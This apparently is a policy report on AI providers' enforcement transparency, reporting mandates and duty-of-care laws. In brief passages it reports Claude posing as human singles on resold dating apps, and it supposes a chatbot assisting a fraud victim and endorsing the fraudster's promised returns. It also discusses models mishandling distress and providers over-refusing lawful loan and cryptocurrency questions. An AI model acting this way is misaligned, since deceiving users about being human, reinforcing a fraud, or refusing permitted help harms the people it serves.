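Anthropic can ban an account for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rule on unsupported countries, and the total combines all three. A ban for threatening murder counts the same as a ban for a fake account that a reseller opened in bulk. Fake accounts probably make up most of the total, since Anthropic's investigators describe resellers that create them by the thousand. Bans for all other reasons would number 114,000 if fake accounts were 99% of the total, and only 11,400 if they were 99.9%. The cyber study covers too few accounts to provide that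 breakdown. Its 832 accounts, collected over a year, equal less than 0.06% of the 1.45 million that Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone.

Bans rose nearly eightfold from that half-year to the next, and Anthropic's page gives no reason. More users, more fraud or stricter enforcement could each have contributed. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. A breakdown by harm would show outsiders whether the overturned bans came mostly from, say, the cyber classifiers or the location checks.

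Anthropic probably has the records needed for the missing breakdown, because it reviews appeals and its staff must generally be able to find out why it banned an account. It did add detail about child safety, the harm with a reporting mandate, although the American mandate does not require companies to publish anything. In January 2026 its page gave a single figure for child safety, 5,005 pieces of content, and by July it had divided its reports into three categories.

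OpenAI's page has a similar emphasis. Its headline figures cover child safety and government requests, and it links to documents that particular laws require, such as its EU reports and an election compliance plan for Brazil. Reports to NCMEC and police demands leave formal records that a company can count, but to count bans by harm, the company must first choose categories and assign each case to one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, treats enforcement statistics and enforcement methods as separate items. Anthropic's ban total is such a statistic, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about which harms the company found.

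### What the EU reports add

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the breakdown that the general pages lack. OpenAI sorts its EU moderation under the Act by type of violation, how it found the content and what it did about it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions called GPTs, a developer forum and the first version of the Sora video generator. Anthropic covers only the Claude.ai features that it considers within the Act.

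Neither company lists its API. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps in which Claude, posing as human singles, had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The operator reached Claude through API resellers, so a report on Claude.ai would not have covered the case even if the victims had lived in Europe.

The categories also suit social networks better than chatbots, as Anthropic complains. A blocked question about engineering a virus has no obvious place among headings meant for posts and product listings. OpenAI's counting rules add to the difficulty. OpenAI counts two actions when it removes an item and closes the account, records warnings to users as suspensions, and sorts complaints by the category the complainant chose, even when its reviewers later find a different violation.

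Even the figures for moderation on a company's "own initiative" are a weak guide to how hard it searches. Kieran Maynard's analysis of the large platforms' filings found that these figures include all moderation a platform started itself, whether software or a person found the content. The share that software detected ranged from zero to about 99%.

Agence Europe reports the European Commission's finding that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, rather than removing content reported as illegal. This is weak evidence against the thesis, because a decision that enforces the terms can also remove illegal content. According to its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI checks content against its own terms first, and considers the law only if the terms allow the content and somebody has alleged that it is illegal. CSAM violates both the terms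 and the law, so its removal counts as enforcement of the terms. Under this method, all the moderation that OpenAI began itself that year counted as enforcement of its terms.

The same report gives better evidence by describing where OpenAI was looking. The company scanned every image and video uploaded to its consumer services for CSAM, and a person reviewed what the scan found. A general classifier for harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors ran on several parts of the service, including conversations that users had chosen to share. OpenAI said human investigators ran targeted searches for fraud. Coverage was most complete for the harm with a reporting mandate, as the thesis predicts, though scanning images for CSAM is also unusually cheap. The account may be out of date for threats, since OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge killer's messages in June 2025.

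A legal duty to accept complaints does not guarantee that anyone will answer them. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's form to report 20 harmful ChatGPT replies about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the reports, according to the center's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

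### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta have published transparency reports for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic, but those reports mainly cover older services. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* points out that Google discloses how many reports it sends to NCMEC but not how many relate to AI. Readers therefore cannot separate what Google found in Gemini from what it found in stored files.

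xAI seems to volunteer less. When Cheon and colleagues gathered companies' public documents in October 2026, they found reports on government data requests from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The xAI documents they cite are a privacy policy and terms of service, neither of which contains enforcement statistics. Yet the public knows that xAI filed about 135,000 child safety reports in 2025, because those reports went to NCMEC and the Senate inquiry discussed them. A mandate can therefore produce a public figure even for a company that publishes little itself.

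A company's list of prohibited uses also gives some indication of which harms it might look for. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that the prohibited-use policies of xAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were much shorter and broader than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. A broad ban lets a company act against almost anything, but outsiders learn little from it about which harms the company has detectors for.

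Google, Meta and X have to use the same EU template to report on their social networks. The European Commission says it is now easy to compare how much platforms moderate in areas such as scams and the protection of minors. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked that claim for the eight largest social platforms in the EU in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. They found faults in the data from all eight, so even a detailed legal duty to publish had not produced figures that outsiders could safely compare. For example, platforms must promptly send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, but X sent almost none for the first 56 days of the second half of 2025, and its median delay was 30.9 days. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

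### Does the law direct monitoring or only publication?

If reporting mandates determined what companies monitor, companies would search less for harms the mandates don't cover. If mandates affected only what companies publish, companies might search just as hard for those harms but publish fewer figures about them. The investigations into biology, cyberattacks and propaganda are evidence against a strong effect on monitoring, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. The EU reports support an effect on publication, because both companies break down their moderation by type of harm where the law requires it but not on their general pages.

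The law still seems to affect some monitoring. Trafficking reports more than tripled when Congress made them compulsory, and Anthropic changed its policy so that it could collect citizenship data during the dispute over export controls. OpenAI also scanned every uploaded image but searched less extensively for fraud. A mandate may therefore affect how much of its service a large company searches more than whether it looks for a serious harm. Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI may not apply to smaller providers, which may be unable to afford a threat-intelligence team and would have less capacity for work the law doesn't require.

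### Do mandates take staff away from other harms?

A mandate could reduce the attention providers give to other harms. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, stronger rewards for the measurable ones lead the worker to neglect the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. An AI provider can easily count the child safety reports it files, but it cannot easily measure how well it recognises vague threats or disguised virus experiments.

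This displacement argument assumes that staff time is limited. But a company can hire more people for the new duty, and the tools they build may help with other harms, which is the opposing spillover argument. Suppose a mandate leads a company to move m people away from another harm and to hire n new ones. Suppose also that each person on the mandated work contributes a share s of a person's work to the other harm, through shared tools or expertise. The effort devoted to the other harm then changes by

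s × (m + n) − m,

which is positive when s is greater than m ÷ (m + n). If the company moves 10 people and hires 30, the other harm gains as long as s exceeds 25%. If it moves 10 and hires nobody, the other harm loses for any s below 100%.

The size of s depends on the tool. A hash list is useless for finding a biologist who is hiding a dangerous experiment. OpenAI's general classifier covers child sexual content, harassment, self-harm and violence, so improving it could help with all four. Location checks can also serve more than one purpose. Anthropic used its country rule to ban two toxin researchers whose requests its biology classifier had mostly let through. No law required that rule either.

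There is even less evidence on m and n. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to strengthen Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, which suggests a company cannot always hire fast enough. However, it did this for a product launch, not a new reporting mandate.

To settle the question, a company would have to publish the hours its staff spend on each harm before and after a new duty begins, and separate new hires from transfers. It would also need to publish its computing costs and the share of conversations it scans for each harm. The EU template already has a table for human resources, as the file list in Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) shows. But the Digital Services Act asks the largest platforms for moderators' language skills, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023),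 so a regulator can't learn how many moderators work on a particular harm, such as fraud.

ChatGPT's new EU duties are a chance to collect such data. The law firm Slaughter and May gives the compliance deadline as January 2027, later than the November date Stanciuc reported. The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, so OpenAI could compare its work there with its work on cyberattacks through the API. If its staff spent fewer hours on API misuse as the deadline approached, that would suggest displacement. Hours alone could not rule out spillover, because better tools might let fewer people catch as much misuse. OpenAI would also need to run the same staged attacks through its API before and after the deadline, and publish the share it detected each time.

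## Would a duty of care widen what providers watch?

A reporting mandate specifies a harm and what companies must do when they find it. A duty of care requires each company to work out which harms its own service might cause, take reasonable steps against them, and justify those steps to a regulator or court. Supporters hope that companies under such a duty would look for harms nobody has listed, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

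Experience in the UK and the EU gives limited support to the hope that a duty of care would widen what providers watch. The UK's Online Safety Act attaches its strongest duties to a list of crimes. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is less specific about which harms count, and the European Commission has used it against addictive design, but the DSA covers few chatbots.

### An idea from workplace safety

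Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, began developing a duty of care for social media in 2018 for the charity Carnegie UK Trust. They borrowed the idea from two older British laws. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires whoever controls a building to take reasonable care of visitors. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The 1974 Act does not list every dangerous machine, so it still applied when factories installed machines invented later.

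In *Online harm reduction* (2019), Woods and Perrin proposed a cycle in which a company measures a harm, takes steps to reduce it and measures it again, and a regulator demands more if the harm has not fallen. Under that system, failing to count a harm would be a problem for the company, because it could not show improvement without a figure.

A general duty of care also makes a company responsible for explaining why it left a harm out of its risk assessment. If the law only lists specific harms, the company can ignore any other harm until legislators add it to the list.

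### How the British duty became a list

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess and reduce risks, but it covers fewer harms than Woods and Perrin wanted. For adults, the main duties concern illegal content. An earlier version of the bill would also have made the largest platforms assess some legal but harmful material. Ministers dropped that requirement in November 2022 after objections about free speech.

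The Act also names more than 130 priority offences, including fraud, and requires services to take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering content that amounts to one of them. Services must still assess and manage the risk of other illegal content, but they need to remove an item only once they know about it. In January 2026, the government added the relevant self-harm offence to the priority list because it wanted platforms to do more about such content. Ministers evidently did not expect the general duty to achieve the same result.

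Ofcom's codes of practice narrow the duty further. A service that adopts all the measures a code recommends for it counts as complying, even if its own assessment found a danger that the code does not address. It may choose different measures, but then it has to prove that they are good enough, so a cautious company will usually follow the code.

Ofcom's announcements in autumn 2026 all concerned harms the law already names. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom (2026) reported in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content. The rules in Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) followed in November. A regulator naturally publicises its work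 on the gravest crimes, so these announcements are weak evidence about what companies assess in private.

The Act's duties to children are more open-ended. Services that children are likely to use must also look for kinds of content that the Act doesn't name, if they present a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. A service that finds such content must tell Ofcom the kind of content and how common it is. This duty is unusual because it covers harms that the law hasn't named. In its 2025 guidance, Ofcom gave the examples of content that promotes hopelessness and content that shames people for their bodies. But the Act excludes harm that comes from the content's financial impact.

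### Which chatbots the British duty covers

Standalone chatbots, which neither search the web nor let users share content, are mostly outside the Act. The exception is those that can generate pornography, which must check users' ages (Ofcom, *AI chatbots and online regulation*, 2025).

After the Grok scandal, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised in February 2026 to make all chatbot providers "abide by illegal content duties", DW reported. The government's amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill gave ministers the power to write the rules later. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, complained in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) that this very broad power was "not matched by substance". Her own amendments would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot without a proper risk assessment. On 18 March, the Lords approved amendments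 creating criminal offences, but the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*.

UK ministers are consulting on how to use their power and are asking whether the rules should also cover image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027.

The proposals would give Ofcom authority over many more chatbots, but only for illegal content. Thirty-one organisations and individuals who backed Kidron objected in March that this would miss systemic harms beyond illegal content, according to MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026). A chatbot that encouraged an adult's delusions without breaking any law could fall outside the duty.

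### Systemic risk in the EU

The DSA requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Act groups the risks into four broad areas:

- illegal content
- fundamental rights, including free expression and consumer protection
- elections, public debate and public security
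- gender-based violence, public health, children, and serious harm to physical or mental well-being

The last area can include harm from lawful content or from the design of the service. Companies must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and eventually publish the assessment and the audit, though they may remove confidential parts.

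The duty applies to ChatGPT's search function, but it is unclear whether it applies to the rest of ChatGPT. It also covers chatbots built into designated platforms, such as Grok on X. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform.

Outsiders will not learn which risks OpenAI has identified until it publishes its first assessment. The first companies under these rules had to comply from August 2023 and published theirs about 15 months later, in November 2024. On the same schedule, OpenAI's would appear in early 2028.

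### Have general duties reached unlisted harms?

The clearest case is TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded adults in France and Spain with points for watching videos and inviting friends. No EU law specifically banned such rewards. In April 2024 the Commission objected that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing whether it was addictive. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August promised not to bring them back in the EU. In February 2026 the Commission went further and provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications.

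A regulator could ask similar questions about chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) describes leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first so they would come back. No reporting mandate covers that practice, but a duty to assess design risks could.

The published assessments are less encouraging. European civil society groups that reviewed the first batch in 2025 complained that companies focused on users' content, said much less about the design of their own services, and gave few figures to show that their measures worked. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The EU's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and poor access to data, not for a bad risk assessment. In Britain, Ofcom's fines in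 2025 were mostly for missing age checks and unanswered requests for information. Both regulators could prove a specific omission more easily than an unreasonable judgement of risk.

General duties have therefore covered some unlisted harms, but in the TikTok cases the regulator raised the problem after the company had launched the feature. Those cases show that the duty gives regulators more to investigate, not that companies look for new harms unprompted.

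### What American legislators have proposed

Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act contains the broadest American duty of care. Developers would have to "exercise reasonable care" when designing and running chatbots to protect users from "reasonably foreseeable" harms, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The Attorney General, state attorneys general and private individuals could sue developers over defective AI systems, according to Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier summary, Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also included regular assessments of psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harms, which the summary of the March 2026 draft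 does not mention.

Senate negotiators have discussed a narrower duty that would require developers to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). That could strengthen monitoring for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the largest companies already watch for, but it would not cover loneliness or fraud. The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. President Trump suggested he would not sign such a bill, and the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

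The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has advanced further, but its duty of care covers a list of harms. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the 2024 version, platforms would have to "exercise reasonable care" when they create and introduce "any design feature", so as to protect minors from certain harms, such as anxiety and depression. A Senate committee approved an amended version on 5 August 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The House had passed its own package in June by 267 votes to 117, after removing the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*).

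Neither version fits chatbots well. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the House bill covers services whose primary purpose is sharing users' content and whose users can find and follow one another. Users of a standalone chatbot don't follow one another. The 2024 Senate text also covered messaging apps and video games, but it defined an online platform as a community forum for users' content.

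Product-liability bills would leave enforcement to victims. Under the AI LEAD Act, as introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, a developer would owe damages if it "failed to exercise reasonable care with respect to the design" of a product and that failure caused harm. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee. A House Democrat has since released another draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The threat of damages could lead a company to look for any harm it might have to pay for. But to collect damages, a victim has to notice the harm and trace it to the chatbot, and the company has to be able to pay. Character.AI, which families have sued over teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

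### Canada and Australia

Canada's previous online harms bill, which died in Parliament in January 2025, would have given social media companies a "duty to act responsibly", but only for seven kinds of content, such as incitement to violence. Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to revive the duty and extend it to chatbots. They argued that a law centred on police reports takes effect only when harm is imminent, whereas risk assessments could improve a chatbot's design earlier. They also argued that the government would have known before the attack what threshold OpenAI used for calling the police if a regulator with power over chatbots had already existed.

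Bill C-34, the government's current proposal, adopts part of that approach by requiring chatbot companies to submit safety plans. Its most specific chatbot rules concern a short list of harms: suicide, self-harm and violence.

Australia's government announced in November 2024 that it would legislate a "digital duty of care" and consulted on the design a year later. It planned to write "enduring categories of harm" into the law, including harm to young people and to mental well-being. Those categories would be much broader than a list of crimes. In the meantime, Australia regulates companion chatbots through industry codes that restrict children's access to particular kinds of material, such as sexual content and content about self-harm.

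### A fraud victim's chatbot

Suppose a fraudster meets a retired man online and says she can invest his savings. Over six weeks he asks a chatbot to polish his messages to her, explain how to buy cryptocurrency, write to the bank that has blocked his payment, and calculate how much he can borrow against his house. The chatbot helps each time and tells him that her promised returns could cover the loan, which he now depends on her to repay.

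A US reporting list does not cover any of this. The man has not threatened anyone or uploaded an illegal image, and the fraudster is not the provider's customer. Adding fraud to the list would help only a little. The duty to report would probably begin only once the provider had actual knowledge of the fraud, which it lacks unless somebody connects the requests, and a report would contain mostly the victim's private messages.

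A general duty of care would first require the company to ask whether its chatbot helps victims pay fraudsters. The company could test the chatbot with invented victims or search a sample of conversations for combinations that suggest fraud, such as a new online friend, a blocked payment and a loan. It might then train the chatbot to warn users and suggest they call their bank, without reporting them to anyone.

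Whether the company must pay for such a system depends on what counts as reasonable. American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 ruling by Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose 1,000 users a year are in the man's position. The system recognises 600 of them, and its warning stops 60 from sending another $10,000 each. It prevents $600,000 of losses, so a company that refused to spend $200,000 on it would look careless. If only 100 users were affected, the system would save $60,000 and the company could reasonably decline.

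To do this calculation, the company must estimate how many users are affected. An explicit duty to assess risks would make it produce that estimate, but a right to sue alone might not, because the estimate could become evidence against the company.

The actual laws and bills would treat the man's case very differently.

| Law or proposal | Does it cover the man's case? | Status in December 2026 |
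|---|---|---|
| US reporting mandates | No | In force |
| UK Online Safety Act | Probably not, because the chatbot's mistaken advice is not itself fraud | In force for some chatbots |
| EU Digital Services Act | Possibly, as a risk to consumer protection, if he used ChatGPT's search function and the problem was widespread | In force |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Probably, as a foreseeable harm to a user | Discussion draft |
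| Senate duty on catastrophic risks | No | Talks stalled in September |
| Kids Online Safety Act | No, because he is an adult | Approved by a Senate committee |
| AI LEAD Act | Possibly, if he could prove that careless design caused his loss | In committee |

Even a company that wanted to protect him might fail, because he reveals the fraud gradually. Peart and colleagues found that most of the models they tested responded badly to distress spread over a long conversation. They also cite a British study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. A provider that makes the reasonable effort a duty of care requires will still miss many people.

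### Free speech and over-caution

A company can more easily check whether it filed a report than whether it took reasonable care. *AI and kids safety need separate solutions not new problems* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises the "vague language and broad scope" of Blackburn's chatbot duty. Codes of practice can make a duty clearer, but they also turn it back into a list, as Ofcom's have done. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the British Act is already too prescriptive and that adding chatbots would make it even more complex.

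Civil libertarians worry that a vague duty of care could let a government decide which lawful speech is harmful. David Inserra of the Cato Institute called KOSA a "dangerous assault on free speech" in a statement that Liu quotes. Senator Edward Markey, who generally supports regulating technology companies, fears that officials could use the bill against LGBTQ+ young people, according to his office's *Markey statement on Commerce Committee markup of KOSA* (2026).

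KOSA's supporters reply that it regulates design, such as endless scrolling, not opinions. That distinction works better for social networks than for chatbots. A rule requiring a chatbot to flatter users less regulates design, but it also changes what the chatbot writes. American courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's text. Peart and colleagues note that a judge in a case against Character.AI declined to rule that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

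A company worried about liability may also refuse too much. In the fraud example, the easiest way to avoid blame is to stop answering questions about loans and cryptocurrency, which would inconvenience thousands of people for every victim it protected. The DSA partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to assess risks to free expression too. A duty that mentions only harm to users gives companies no such reason to limit their refusals.

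### Paperwork, small companies and private conversations

A company can write a thorough risk assessment without improving its detection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, therefore proposes requiring chatbot companies to test their products for risks to minors and publish the results. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT for Teens failed to reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that its proposed duty would probably have made OpenAI find and fix this problem. That is speculative, since OpenAI already runs such tests. The stronger argument for publication is that outsiders could compare companies and repeat the tests. Government auditors, as in the Senate proposal, could also test for harms that a company had left out.

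Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. A $500,000 assessment would take 5% of revenue at a company that earns $10 million and 0.005% at one that earns $10 billion. The British Act takes a provider's size and capacity into account, and the DSA applies its risk duties only to the largest services. But Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, and some of those come from small companies. Requiring a few basic tests from every provider would cost less than requiring full assessments and leave fewer gaps than covering only the largest services.

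The most serious objection to a duty of care for chatbots concerns privacy. A company that must look for every foreseeable harm has a reason to analyse every conversation and learn more about its users. LaCasse reports in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects KOSA's duty to lead to age checks that require sensitive documents or face scans.

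The DSA bars governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor, and Ofcom's codes may not recommend automated scanning of content that users communicate privately. Companies can also learn a great deal without reading anyone's messages by testing chatbots with invented users, as Peart and colleagues did. Such tests show how a chatbot responds to a fraud victim, but to learn how many victims are using it, a company would have to analyse at least a sample of real conversations.
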